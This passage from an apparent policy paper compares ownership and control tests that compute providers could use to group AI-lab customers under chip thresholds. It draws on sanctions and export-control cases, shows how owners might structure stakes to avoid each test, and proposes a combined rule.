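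The index ranks the two cases in the same order as IFRS 10, which calls the first unclear and finds no power in the second. P scores zero in D because the 74 percent shareholder always decides the vote. A provider with a full share register could calculate these scores without judging anyone's intentions. But the index assumes that every shareholder votes and that none are allies, so it understates the power of a founder whose friends always vote with her.

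Aminadav and Papaioannou found large and lasting differences between countries. Control by families and governments was pervasive in civil-law countries, such as those in continental Europe. Large blocks of shares were common almost everywhere, though less so in common-law countries such as the United States and Britain. A 50 percent test would therefore probably miss more controlling owners in some countries than in others, and a compute provider with customers worldwide could not assume that the American pattern is typical.

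Both studies cover listed companies, but many AI developers are young, private and still controlled by their founders. For those developers, special voting shares may matter more than scattered shareholders. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, against about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. A 50 percent test that counts shares rather than votes can miss founders who control such companies.

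### Where each test goes wrong

At 25 percent, the errors come mainly from investors' stakes. Companies that supply chips, cloud services or money to AI labs often take stakes of 25 to 50 percent, including in labs that compete with them. Counting Alibaba and Moonshot as one customer, or Meta and Scale, treats a commercial investment as common direction of AI training. Counting votes would correct the error for Scale but not for Moonshot, because Alibaba's 36 percent of the votes exceeds the threshold even though the other shareholders could together outvote it.

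Raising the line to 50 percent removes those errors but misses P's control of C and Musk's position at Tesla, which both rest on less than half. A provider needs a different remedy for each case. C has a dominant shareholder, so a provider can find P's control by studying the other holders. At Tesla, the stronger evidence is Musk's job as chief executive and his record of moving chips between companies, which no calculation from the share register would reveal.

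Accounting control classifies the investors correctly and, under IFRS 10, probably C too. It is based on who makes decisions, including those about budgets and senior staff, which are two of the four signs. It fails for High-Flyer and DeepSeek because a person, rather than a company, controls both, and it would fail for a trust that elects boards without any claim on profits. A provider could borrow the standard's definition of power, apply it to people and trusts as well as companies, and drop the requirement for returns, but it would then have to make the judgment itself.

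### Why not look at use instead?

A critic could fairly object that ownership is the wrong evidence. The provider wants to know who directs the training, and because the training happens on its own machines, it can see whether the same engineers log in to two accounts, whether one card pays for both, and whether large files pass between them. If X gave F to her brother but kept running it, the logins might still show her staff working on both accounts. Evidence from use would also separate the weather-model and drug-discovery companies that one fund owns, since their staff never work on each other's projects. At Rainier, it would point to Anthropic, as would the export rule on who uses more than half of a data center's compute, while ownership of the buildings points to Amazon.

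The objection is strong, because two of the four signs are records of use. The main reply is that a provider can check ownership before it supplies any chips, whereas logs exist only once the work has begun. Suppose two sister firms each rent 400 H100s for 30 days, one after the other. The first trains a model halfway and copies the unfinished weights to the second firm's account, where the run continues. That copy may be the first visible link between the accounts, and by then the first firm has used 288,000 chip-hours, half the run. An ownership check on the first day would have found their common parent. If the rule forbids supply to unverified customers, a warning at the halfway point may be too late.

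A group can also hide how it uses compute more easily than it can hide who owns its firms. It can give each account different staff, encrypt the files and pass the weights through another provider. It can lie about its owners too, but then a named officer has signed a false declaration, which the provider can treat as a breach of contract. Closer inspection of use also intrudes on honest customers, because a provider that reads files to check whether two projects are related sees their code and data.

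The reply defends ownership only as the earliest available evidence. That is a weak reason to keep counting two firms as one customer for a year while their logs show separate teams, separate data and no shared weights. Ownership also doesn't help when a contractor trains a model ordered by an unrelated client, because the provider learns nothing about the client by checking who owns the contractor. The provider's best lead in that case is who receives the weights.

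## Testing each threshold against minority stakes built to avoid it

The investors in those nine pairs bought their stakes for business reasons, probably without considering any percentage in a compute rule. Once a rule applies stricter checks at a given ownership percentage, some owners will arrange their holdings to avoid them. The structures they would use are common and have legitimate purposes, so a supervisor has to look for signs that a structure exists mainly to hide who controls the firm.

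### A stake just under the line

P owns 60 percent of A. If P sold 10.1 percentage points and kept 49.9 percent, A would leave the group under the 50 percent test, and B would leave with it. The group counted from X would shrink from 900 chips to 450 (7,124,400 TPP). The buyers would pay P for the shares, but P would give up about a tenth of A's future profits and the certainty of winning every vote.

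P may lose little practical control by holding 49.9 percent of A instead of a majority. The investors who hold 40 percent could outvote P only if nearly all the buyers of the other 10.1 points joined them. An accountant using IFRS 10 might still find that P controls A, but one using the US voting model would not.

The same sale would not take P below the 25 percent threshold. To get below it, P would have to sell 35.1 percentage points of A, and the investors who hold 40 percent could then outvote it. P would also lose a veto in some countries. In Britain, for example, a company needs a 75 percent majority to change its articles of association, so anyone with more than 25 percent of the votes can block a change.

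But the 25 percent test is much easier to avoid if the provider multiplies the stakes along the chain from X to A. X owns 55 percent of P, so her multiplied stake in A drops below 25 percent once P holds less than about 45.5 percent of A. P would need to sell only 14.6 percentage points, and a pyramid with more levels would lower her multiplied stake without any sale by P. The EU rule prevents this, since X controls P and P would still hold more than 25 percent of A.

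A stake of 49.9 or 24.9 percent is the most obvious sign of possible avoidance, and it deserves more scrutiny if the holder used to have more and the board did not change after the sale. A supervisor with exact data could also count stakes across many companies. If far more owners held 49 to 50 percent than 50 to 51, avoidance would be a likely reason. The count is harder to interpret around 25 percent, where the veto gives owners a reason to stay just above the line. These counts can't be taken from the UK register, because it leaves out most stakes of 25 percent or less and reports the rest in bands. The enforcement cases below are evidence that people use these structures, but not of how many do.

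### Friendly holders

A friendly holder owns shares in their own name but votes them as someone else wishes. An owner with 50.5 percent who sells one percentage point to a friendly holder drops to 49.5 percent but can still count on 50.5 percent of the votes. That sale is enough to avoid a 50 percent test that looks at one owner at a time.

With a 25 percent threshold, one friend could take all 35.1 points that P has to give up in A. But the friend would appear on A's form as a large owner, and the provider might ask who this person is. To keep everyone off the form and still have a majority, P needs more friends. If every holder must stay below a threshold of *L* percent, *n* holders together have less than *n* × *L* percent, so they can have a majority only if *n* × *L* is more than 50. P is one of the *n*, so it needs 50 / *L* friends, rounded down.

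| Threshold | Most that P can keep | Points P must sell from 60 percent | Friends needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 49.9 percent | 10.1 | 1 |
| 25 percent | 24.9 percent | 35.1 | 2 |
| 15 percent | 14.9 percent | 45.1 | 3 |
| 10 percent | 9.9 percent | 50.1 | 5 |

Each extra friend may quarrel with P, sell the shares or reveal the arrangement. If each had a one in ten chance of doing so during a project, independently of the others, the arrangement would fail 10 percent of the time with one friend, 19 percent with two and 41 percent with five. P would also find it awkward to enforce a secret promise, because P would have to describe the promise to a court.

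Lowering the threshold therefore makes this structure more expensive but not impossible. Supervisors can trace the money behind the shares. A friend is probably holding them for P if the friend bought them with a loan from P, sends the dividends back to P or needs P's consent to sell.

### Deripaska's 44.95 percent of En+

The US Treasury has negotiated over a stake just under 50 percent in public. In April 2018, OFAC sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska. It also named the energy and metals group En+, in which he held about 70 percent, and the aluminum producer Rusal, which En+ controlled. After eight months of talks, the US Treasury (2018) told Congress that it would free the companies but not Deripaska, on these terms:

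- His stake in En+ would fall to 44.95 percent and could not rise again.
- He would vote no more than 35 percent. A trust would vote the other 9.95 points the same way as the majority of the other shareholders.
- Independent outsiders would vote the shares of holders with family or professional ties to him. They would also vote those of VTB Bank, which was taking over En+ shares pledged to it as collateral.
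- He could nominate at most four of the twelve directors.

OFAC lifted the sanctions on both companies in January 2019, according to Willkie's *Rusal and two other energy companies removed from SDN list* (2019).

If OFAC had never named En+ and Rusal, cutting Deripaska's stake to 49.9 percent would have taken them outside its 50 percent test. Because it had named them, it could ask for more, and most of the extra terms deal with friendly shareholders and low turnout. With 44.95 percent of the votes, Deripaska would have needed allies with only a little over 5 percent for a majority, and he could have won alone at any meeting where turnout was below 89.9 percent. Capping his votes at 35 percent lowered that turnout threshold to 70 percent.

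With a 44.95 percent stake, Oleg Deripaska no longer owns enough of En+ for it to count as his under the 50 percent test, but it still does under the 25 percent test. Rusal also narrowly counts as his at 25 percent, because En+ was to own 56.88 percent of it, which gives him an indirect stake of 25.6 percent. Under the accounting-control test, he would probably control neither company, if the voting terms work as written.

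KYC360's *The new Deripaska rule* asked why the Treasury had not made Deripaska give up much more, since he kept 35 percent of the votes and a third of the board seats. It cited OFAC's own advice to be careful with companies that a blocked person might control through a minority stake. The criticism is partly fair, because someone with a third of the seats and the largest block of votes is bound to have influence. The Treasury relied on supervision to limit that influence. En+ and Rusal had to certify every month that they were complying with the terms, hand over board minutes, and report planned changes in shareholdings or directors, and OFAC could sanction them again.

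Deripaska gave up about 25 percentage points of ownership without receiving any cash, and his future dividends go into a blocked account. He was complying with a settlement, not secretly avoiding a threshold, so the case is a better guide to what a supervisor may demand than to how evasion works. Few compute providers could vet a customer's directors or read its minutes every quarter.

### Kerimov's trust and the legal opinion

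A group can also hide a stake through a trust, and the register may then show no percentage for the person behind it. According to OFAC (2025), the San Francisco venture capital firm GVA Capital handled such an investment for Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch. GVA's managers visited him in France in 2016, and he agreed to put $20 million into a US company. The money came through Prosperity Investments, a Guernsey partnership later owned by Heritage Trust, which was set up in Delaware in 2017.

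OFAC sanctioned Kerimov in April 2018. In May, GVA obtained a legal opinion that concluded Prosperity was not blocked because no sanctioned person nominally owned 50 percent of it. OFAC says this was wrong because Kerimov kept an interest in the trust. Comsure's *Guernsey-based Prosperity Investments, LP, linked to OFAC $216 million fine* (2025) explains that the 50 percent test applies to companies, while any interest a blocked person has in a trust blocks the whole asset. The legal opinion also warned GVA against any sale that involved Kerimov, even indirectly.

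GVA nevertheless kept working through Kerimov's nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, and tried several times to sell or distribute the shares. In June 2025 OFAC imposed the maximum penalty, $215,988,868. The facts here are OFAC's findings, since the penalty notice is neither a settlement nor an admission, as Paul Weiss' *OFAC Imposes $216 Million Penalty on Silicon Valley Venture Capital Firm* (2025) notes.

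If an AI lab belonged to a trust like this one, a provider using the US bank rule would record the trustee's name. A 50 percent test based on registered owners would also identify only the trustee. Accountants might look beyond the trustee, because a relative can be a de facto agent, but only if someone told them about the nephew.

OFAC found that in 2019 GVA sent the terms of a proposed sale to Gadzhiev before formally proposing it to the trust's American fiduciary, whose approval it needed. The equivalent at an AI lab would be sending a training budget to an outsider before the board sees it. GVA's managers also knew whom they had met in France, and OFAC warned against relying on "formalistic ownership arrangements" in such a situation. A provider's sales team may likewise have negotiated a large order with someone not named on any of the forms, so the compliance staff should ask the sales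 team.

Hiding a stake also has drawbacks for its owner. The fiduciary turned down the 2019 sale. It is unclear whether Kerimov wanted that sale, but he plainly depended on a person who could refuse it. His advisers also had to keep the paperwork secret. GVA certified in 2021 that it had answered OFAC's subpoena in full, with about 173 documents, then produced some 1,300 more after OFAC announced that it planned a penalty. Supervisors should therefore check a file against other sources even when they have a signed statement that it is complete.

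### The founder's second company

X can register a sister firm, F, and own all of it without a friend's help or a sale. She would pay a filing fee and might anger P's investors if F took work that P could have done. The percentage tests identify F only if the ownership chart starts from X, and the accounting-control test leaves F out either way. If she held F through a company in a place with a closed ownership register, the percentage tests would also miss F unless she disclosed her ownership.

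The allegations against Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, involve several firms with links of this kind. US authorities suspect it helped move advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers in breach of export controls. They have been investigating since 2024, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

Megaspeed's ownership changed twice in 2023. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang’s other business* (2026) reports that a Chinese gaming group sold it in March to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, joined the board that month and left in November. The next owner was Swiftdata, a Singapore company only weeks old. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that Megaspeed and Swiftdata list the same director and the same secretary as their only officers.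 When a reporter visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, an interior design firm was using it, and the firm's co-founder said he had never heard of Swiftdata, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*.

Each new owner in these transfers took the whole company, so no percentage was at issue. The useful question is whether the owner on record is also the person in charge. Nvidia said in 2025 that a company based outside China wholly owned and ran Megaspeed, which had no Chinese shareholders, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*. If that was accurate, a check on shares would have found nothing. Yet Huang remained a senior figure after she left the board, and Megaspeed says she stayed until 30 August 2025, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities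 procured Nvidia chips, records show*. Hers could have been an ordinary management job, so this does not prove that she controlled the company.

The Malaysian firm MSFusion is closer to F. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts listed it as a subsidiary, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026), so all three tests would have counted the two as one customer then. By November 2026, corporate records listed a Cayman Islands holding company as MSFusion's owner. MSFusion denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed, but The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* reports that the two share a director. MSFusion also shares a secretary and a registered address with two of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. Under the new ownership, a provider could combine the two firms under a percentage test only if it learned who owns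 the Cayman company. The shared director is a reason to ask, though professional directors and secretaries often serve unrelated firms.

Trade between firms is another sign. Huang owned VFO International, a Hong Kong company, and was its director until June 2025. The Straits Times found 105 trade entries for VFO. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary was the buyer in 90 of them, and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix was the buyer in 10. Another 13 entries ran the other way. A compute provider might see something similar if one customer repeatedly paid another's bills or passed rented chips on to it.

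Debt can connect companies that hold no shares in each other. In June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged equipment and other assets to Apex, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, and the pledge was still active in November 2026. The pledge doesn't link the companies under any of the three tests, because a lender's security is only a protective right. Apex also reportedly paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity. Prepayments that large can give a customer strong influence over what its supplier builds.

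On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put seven firms on the Entity List by name, including Megaspeed, Swiftdata, MSFusion and Apex. Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, listing Swiftdata alone would not have restricted the others. Had the rule been in force, it would have covered the subsidiaries but apparently not MSFusion, unless a listed party also owned half of its Cayman parent. Naming firms one by one can also introduce errors. The list describes PT Megaspeed International as Malaysian, but International Business Times UK's *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry says it is not. Megaspeed's accounts show a subsidiary with almost the same name in Indonesia.

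The listing is based on a risk of diversion and does not establish that any firm diverted chips. Alibaba calls the inclusion of Apex erroneous. Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records covering $13.3 billion in contracts, but Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* notes that the records do not identify who ultimately used the computing capacity. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether it would have been a mistake to treat these firms as separate customers.

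### Votes without shares, and shares on option

A founder can raise money by selling shares with no votes, or with fewer votes than her own. In the earlier example, the founder with ten votes a share escapes any test that counts shares, but not the accounting-control test or the EU definition. Investors usually pay less for shares with fewer or no votes, but she may well have wanted this structure regardless of the tests. The structure is visible in the articles of association, which set out the votes for each class.

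Options are harder to detect. Suppose P sells 10.1 percentage points of its stake in A to a bank but keeps the right to buy them back within two years at the same price. P pays the bank a fee and bears little risk of losing control of A. The share register now lists P's stake as 49.9 percent, so P and A count as separate customers under the 50 percent test. IFRS 10 would probably count the votes P could regain, but the US voting model usually wouldn't.

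Under US disclosure rules for large holdings in listed companies, a person counts as already owning any shares she has the right to acquire within 60 days. A compute rule could count options in the same way, but with a longer period, since many training runs last more than two months. The provider would still have to ask for the option agreement. It would have reason to ask if the buyer of a stake had no interest in AI, or if the price did not seem to have been negotiated.

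### Selling shortly before a deadline

A rule with a start date, or a test that the provider runs once a year, gives companies a reason to sell shares temporarily. The Affiliates Rule is due to take effect again on 10 January 2027. A listed company with 55 percent of a subsidiary could sell six percentage points on 8 January, hold 49 percent on the day of the check, and buy the shares back in March. An AI group could do the same around its provider's tier review and finish a two-month training run before buying the shares back.

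The timing of a sale alone proves little, because a rule that restricts majority-owned firms is meant to persuade some owners to sell, and an honest seller will also want to finish before the deadline. OFAC advises Americans to check that a reported sale really took place and was not a sham. Signs of a sham include an unpaid purchase price, a right to buy the shares back, and a buyer who appeared within days. After a real sale, the new owner usually asks for a board seat or at least for the financial accounts. An AI lab's user permissions on the provider's machines are less useful evidence, because they would probably stay the same whether or not the sale was real.

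The provider can also make the sale less useful by counting the largest stake an owner held in the past year, so that a sale in January changes nothing until the following January. The National Law Review (2026) advises exporters to look for change-of-control notices in their contracts before the Affiliates Rule returns. A compute provider needs a broader clause, because an owner that drops from 55 to 49 percent may keep control, and the customer would then have nothing to report.

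### What each test misses and what it costs to escape

In the table, "avoided" means the provider counts the firms separately even though the same people still direct both. The accounting column uses IFRS 10 unless it mentions the US voting model.

| Structure | 25 percent test | 50 percent test | Accounting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of 49.9 percent | Not avoided, unless multiplication takes the stake below 25 percent | Avoided | Usually not avoided if the other holders are scattered; avoided under the US voting model |
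| Shares with friendly holders | Avoided with one friend, or two to keep every name off the form | Avoided with one friend | Not avoided if the accountant learns that the friends act for the owner |
| Sister firm of the founder | Not avoided if the chart starts from the founder | Not avoided if the chart starts from the founder | Avoided |
| High-vote shares | Avoided if the provider counts shares only | Avoided if the provider counts shares only | Not avoided |
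| Sale with an option to buy back | Avoided if the remaining stake is below 25 percent | Avoided | Usually not avoided; often avoided under the US voting model |
| Sale just before a deadline | Avoided after a large sale, if the provider checks on one day | Avoided after a small sale, if the provider checks on one day | Not avoided if the seller can still direct the firm |

The tests differ more clearly in how much an owner must give up to avoid them than in the number of rows in which each fails. An owner just above half can avoid the 50 percent test by selling one percentage point to someone she trusts. To avoid the 25 percent test, a direct owner must give up a quarter of the company or more and trust more people to keep the arrangement secret.

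The accounting-control test has no percentage threshold, so to avoid it P would have to give up its power over A or hide it. Suppose P gives A's other investors a veto over the annual budget. If they use the veto, P has lost control of A, and the two firms should count as separate customers. If they are friends who approve whatever P sends them, P still controls A. The supervisor can ask when the investors last changed a budget and whether they received budgets in time to read them.

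A group will restructure its ownership only if the lower tier is worth what it gives up. If the full check is light, hardly any group will give up a quarter of a company to avoid it, though some might still sell one percentage point. If the provider must refuse service to unverified firms, or if the customer has something to conceal, the group may even be willing to have a trust and a loyal relative hold shares.

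### The price of a control test in British and EU law

British sanctions law covers control as well as ownership, and the courts have found the control part difficult. Under the 2019 Russia sanctions regulations, an asset freeze extends to a company if a sanctioned person holds more than half of its shares or votes, or can appoint or remove most of its board. It also applies if one could reasonably expect that person to get their way in most or significant matters, by whatever means. This second condition has no percentage threshold, so a sanctioned person can't avoid it just by selling 1 percent to a friend.

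The Court of Appeal considered the condition on 6 October 2023 in Mints v National Bank Trust. The bank, which is almost entirely owned by Russia's central bank, was suing the businessman Boris Mints and others. The defendants wanted the case paused, arguing that the central bank's governor and President Putin, both under sanctions, controlled the bank. The court settled the appeal by holding that the case could continue regardless of who controlled the bank. It added that it would have found control, because nothing in the condition's wording excludes power that comes from political office. The judges accepted that on this reading Putin might control every company in Russia, and said that any remedy was a matter for the government and Parliament.

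Six weeks later, on 15 November, the High Court read the same words more narrowly in Litasco v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa. Litasco, a Swiss oil trader owned by Lukoil, was suing a buyer for an unpaid debt. The buyer said sanctions barred it from paying because Lukoil's sanctioned founder Vagit Alekperov, or else Putin, controlled Litasco. The judge rejected both arguments and gave judgment for Litasco. In his view, the condition concerns influence a person already has over the company's affairs, so Putin's ability to take a company over if he chose was not enough. He distinguished Mints as a case about a public body.

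On the broad reading, anyone who could take charge of a lab counts as controlling it. A compute provider that applied this to a country with a powerful president might end up treating the whole country as one customer, merging firms that should be separate. On the narrow reading, the provider has to find influence that someone already exercises, so it misses firms that should be merged when a hidden owner conceals that influence. The Mints remarks were not necessary to the decision, which left lower courts some room to depart from them.

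The British Foreign Office responded within weeks, saying in October 2023 that it did not generally regard Putin as controlling every Russian company merely because he is president. Government guidance in November ruled out any presumption that a sanctioned official controls the private firms in his country. In Hellard v Rossiysky Kredit Bank (2024), the High Court distinguished legal control from practical control, and existing control from control that someone might acquire. It did not accept that Putin controlled the Russian banks in that case. Guidance and rulings in this area change often, so anyone who borrows the British wording should check for later ones.

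British guidance also differs from OFAC's on combining the stakes of several sanctioned holders. OFAC adds them together, while the British guidance does so only if the holders have a joint arrangement or one controls the other's rights. The British approach is better for compute, though it requires the supervisor to find the arrangement.

EU sanctions guidance tests both ownership and control. In July 2024 the Council of the EU changed the ownership threshold from "more than 50 percent" to "50 percent or more". The guidance also lists signs of control, such as the power to appoint most of the board, control over most of the votes through an agreement with other shareholders, or the right to use the company's assets. Meeting one of these is normally enough to establish control, but the company may show that the sanctioned person does not in fact control it. This leaves the party that holds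 the documents to establish the facts, much as Red Flag 29 does for undisclosed stakes.

The EU's Court of Justice has been strict about wholly owned companies. In 2012 it dismissed an appeal by Melli Bank, a London bank wholly owned by a sanctioned Iranian parent. The bank argued that it had done nothing wrong itself, but the court held that the Council did not need to show that it had, because a sanctioned parent might put pressure on the companies it owns. The same reasoning would justify counting P and a wholly owned lab as one customer from the first day. It is weaker for C, where P would have to keep winning votes at meetings that the other shareholders are free to attend.

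## Combining the tests in one workable rule

Two American laws already deal with owners without a majority by combining the size of their stake with other ties, such as board seats, loans and contracts.

### The Federal Reserve's bands

A company that controls an American bank comes under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. By statute, 25 percent of any class of a bank's voting shares amounts to control, and so does the power to elect most of its directors. Below that level the Fed can still find a "controlling influence", and for decades it judged this case by case. Randal Quarles, then its vice chair for supervision, joked that understanding the results took "a long apprenticeship in the subtle hermeneutics of Federal Reserve lore", according to National Law Review's *Will Recent Clarification of Control in Regulation Y Translate to Regulation W?*

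In 2020 the Federal Reserve published a set of presumptions of control, which an investor can try to overturn. They appear in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021). Any one tie in the table is enough to presume control, and an investor in a higher band is also subject to the bands below it.

| Investor's voting stake | Board | Senior managers | Business ties, as a share of the firm's yearly revenue or expenses |
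|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent or more | 25 percent or more of the directors, or the power to make or block major decisions | The investor's employee or director is chief executive, or two of them are senior managers | 10 percent or more |
| 10 percent or more | More than 25 percent of a committee that can bind the firm, or a contest for 25 percent of the board | As above | 5 percent or more, or any business not on market terms |
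| 15 percent or more | The chair | One is a senior manager | 2 percent or more |

So an investor that accounts for 6 percent of a firm's expenses is presumed to control the firm if it holds 12 percent of the votes, but not if it holds 8 percent. An investor with less than 10 percent of the votes and none of these ties is presumed not to control the firm.

Whatever the voting stake, the Fed presumes that an investor has control if it runs the firm under a management contract, holds a third or more of its total equity, or consolidates it under US accounting rules. Mayer Brown (2020) called the consolidation presumption a sharp departure from the Fed's earlier approach. The Fed also presumes control if an investor had control within the past two years and still has at least 15 percent of the votes, unless an unaffiliated holder has half or more of each class of votes.

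For compute, the business-ties presumption is the least useful part. AI labs spend much of their money on chips, so a cloud company with 5 percent of a lab's votes could easily supply 10 percent of its expenses. Amazon would avoid this presumption at Anthropic only because its shares have no votes. The equity presumption would cover Meta's stake in Scale AI because 49 percent is more than a third, even though Meta's shares reportedly have no votes either. Both presumptions would treat a supplier or investor as the company in control.

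The look-back and the exception for a firm with a majority owner are both worth copying. The look-back makes a quick sale less useful. But the presumptions apply only to investors that are companies, so a compute rule would have to extend them to people or it would miss X's control of F.

### The 2025 limits on foreign-influenced firms

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on 4 July 2025, denies several clean-energy tax credits to firms with certain ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The restricted owners include those governments, companies based there, most of their citizens and firms on several US lists. The New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report No. 1527* (2026) sets out when an unlisted firm counts as "foreign-influenced". Any one of these is enough:

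- a single restricted owner has at least 25 percent of the firm
- several restricted owners together have at least 40 percent
- the firm issued at least 15 percent of its debt to restricted lenders
- a restricted owner has direct authority to appoint a director or a senior executive

For three of the credits, a firm also counts as foreign-influenced if, in the previous tax year, it paid a restricted company under a contract that gives that company "effective control" of the firm's production. Such control includes an unrestricted right to decide when a plant operates, who may buy its output or who may see its critical data. An AI lab's contracts could contain close equivalents, such as a right to decide when training runs start or who receives the weights.

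The percentages are clear, but much else in the law is not. The Treasury and the IRS issued Notice 2026-15 on 12 February 2026, and it still appeared to be the latest guidance in early December. It deals mainly with a separate test of where components come from. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026) describes its guidance on the ownership definitions as limited. Cleary Gottlieb's *New U.S. Tax Guidance on Prohibited Foreign Entity Rules for Tax Credits* found that the notice does not clarify those definitions and gives only one example of effective control.

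In April 2026 the New York State Bar Association asked for guidance on 31 points. One was whether the 25 and 40 percent thresholds refer to votes or to value. Another was when the test applies, because the law defines an influenced firm by its ties "during the taxable year" but determines its status on the last day of that year. If only the last day counts, a restricted owner could sell its stake in December and the stake would not count for that year.

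The 40 percent test and the debt test both need a list of restricted parties. If a compute rule counted any lender, a startup that owed 15 percent of its debt to its local bank would be grouped with the bank and the bank's other borrowers. Even with a list, vague definitions cause trouble. Mondaq's *Navigating FEOC Restrictions To Keep Energy Deals Moving Forward* warns that a standard license might count as effective control and that routine borrowing might count too, because the statute does not define "debt". A compute rule can adopt this law's 25 percent threshold for a single owner and use contract rights as evidence of control.

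### An illustrative rule for compute

The following rule combines these ideas with the three tests. A rule-maker could change its figures.

1. The provider draws the ownership chart from people downward. It merges a firm with its owner if the owner has 50 percent or more of the votes, counted level by level, or includes the firm in its consolidated accounts. The power to appoint or remove most of the board counts as half the votes.
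2. If an owner falls short of that but has at least 25 percent of the votes or of the shares, the provider presumes that the two are one customer. The customer can rebut this with evidence on the four signs of who directs training. The presumption does not apply if an unrelated holder has 50 percent or more of the votes.
3. Below 25 percent, the provider treats the firms as separate customers unless it finds a warning sign from a published list. It then inquires, and merges them only if the four signs point to the same people.
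4. A firm's compute counts in full toward every group it belongs to, and the firm goes into the tier for the largest total. Two groups do not merge because they share a member.
5. An officer of the customer signs a statement of its ownership, and the provider checks again whenever the ownership changes.

The automatic merge is based only on votes, so if someone owned 51 percent of a lab through non-voting shares, the presumption would apply instead, and the lab could explain who runs it.

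When a firm stays merged under the presumption, its subsidiaries are merged too. This removes the easiest way to avoid the 50 percent test. If P kept only 49.9 percent of A, A would fall into the presumption band, and unless A rebutted the presumption, A's 45 percent of B would still count as P's. To avoid this, P would have to reduce its stake in A below 25 percent.

To rebut the presumption, a customer would have to show that someone other than the owner's people approves its training runs and can dismiss the team. The main evidence would be budget approvals, board minutes and employment contracts. A letter from the customer's managers would not be enough if the owner can replace them. The rule could give the customer 30 days to respond. During that time it could keep the chips it has but not rent more, and if it sent nothing, it would still be counted as one customer with the owner.

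The list of warning signs needs to be short and specific, or compliance staff will investigate every venture investor. It could include:

- a chief executive who runs both firms
- an option or convertible loan that would bring an owner to 25 percent
- an owner that had 25 percent within the past two years and still has 15, as in the Fed's look-back
- a shareholder whose identity or stake the customer won't disclose
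- the same engineers or payment card on both accounts, or unfinished weights passing between them

When two competitors own a joint lab equally, full counting adds the whole lab to each owner's total. Both owners stay below the threshold and remain separate customers. The owner that doesn't run the lab cannot rebut its link to the lab, because it has exactly half the votes. A rule-maker who finds this unfair could write "more than 50 percent", which would move both owners into the presumption band, where a link can be rebutted.

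The signed statement should cover every holder, including small ones, and list votes, options and appointment rights as of one date, with changes reported within the EU's 28-day limit. Borrowers already seek similar assurances from lenders about their status under the 2025 tax law, Norton Rose Fulbright says, because a project with too much debt to restricted lenders could lose its credits. Notice 2026-15 also lets a taxpayer rely on a supplier's certificate about where its components came from. A compute rule could likewise let the provider rely on the signed statement unless it has reason to know the statement is wrong.

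### The example group under every test

X directs most of the votes in P, A, B and F, so those four merge automatically, with 900 chips between them.

The test that applies to C depends on which accounting standards P uses. If P reports under the international standards, it probably consolidates C, and the two are merged automatically. If P uses US rules, its 49 percent stake in C falls into the presumption band. If C's only evidence is the minutes of a board that P elected, it can't rebut the presumption, so C stays in the group either way.

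P's 26 percent stake in D would also raise the presumption, but another shareholder has 74 percent, so it does not apply. The share register is enough to establish this. D's 200 chips count with those of that shareholder's other firms, if she has any. The final group is P, A, B, C and F, with 1,200 chips.

| Test | Firms merged | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Above 12,000,000 TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
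| No grouping | None; P and C are the largest accounts | 300 each | 4,749,600 each | No |
| 25 percent, P's stakes multiplied | P, A, B, C, D | 1,250 | 19,790,000 | Yes |
| 25 percent, X's stakes multiplied | P, A, C, F | 1,000 | 15,832,000 | Yes |
| 25 percent, EU definition including control | P, A, B, C, D, F | 1,400 | 22,164,800 | Yes |
| 50 percent level by level, from P | P, A, B | 750 | 11,874,000 | No, by 8 chips |
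| 50 percent level by level, from X | P, A, B, F | 900 | 14,248,800 | Yes |
| Accounting control, IFRS 10 | P, A, B, C | 1,050 | 16,623,600 | Yes |
| Accounting control, US voting model | P, A, B | 750 | 11,874,000 | No, by 8 chips |
| Combined rule | P, A, B, C, F | 1,200 | 18,998,400 | Yes |
| Combined rule, if C rebuts the presumption | P, A, B, F | 900 | 14,248,800 | Yes |

No single test groups the same five firms as the combined rule, although IFRS accounts would if X held P and F through a holding company. Most of the tests put the group above the threshold, but its membership still matters. D would face the full check under two versions of the 25 percent test because of chips it has no connection with, and if F didn't exist, the group's tier would depend on whether C belonged to it.

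Two groups with the same shareholdings can still get different treatment, because only the one that reports under US rules gets a chance to separate C. The difference is smaller than under the accounting test alone, which put the two groups in different tiers. The rule-maker could remove the difference by letting any firm below 50 percent rebut, but the provider would then spend time reviewing rebuttals from firms whose parent has already told investors that it controls them.

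The combined rule would probably reach the right answer for all nine pairs of real companies. It would presume that each of these pairs is one customer: Meta and Scale, Alibaba and Moonshot, and, if the exact stake is 25 percent or more, Microsoft and OpenAI. Based on public evidence, each lab could rebut that presumption. Tesla and SpaceX share a chief executive, so the provider would inquire and probably merge them. But this is weak evidence for the rule, which was designed to correct errors found in those same pairs. A fair test would use companies that played no part in its design.

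### Cost, certainty and disputes

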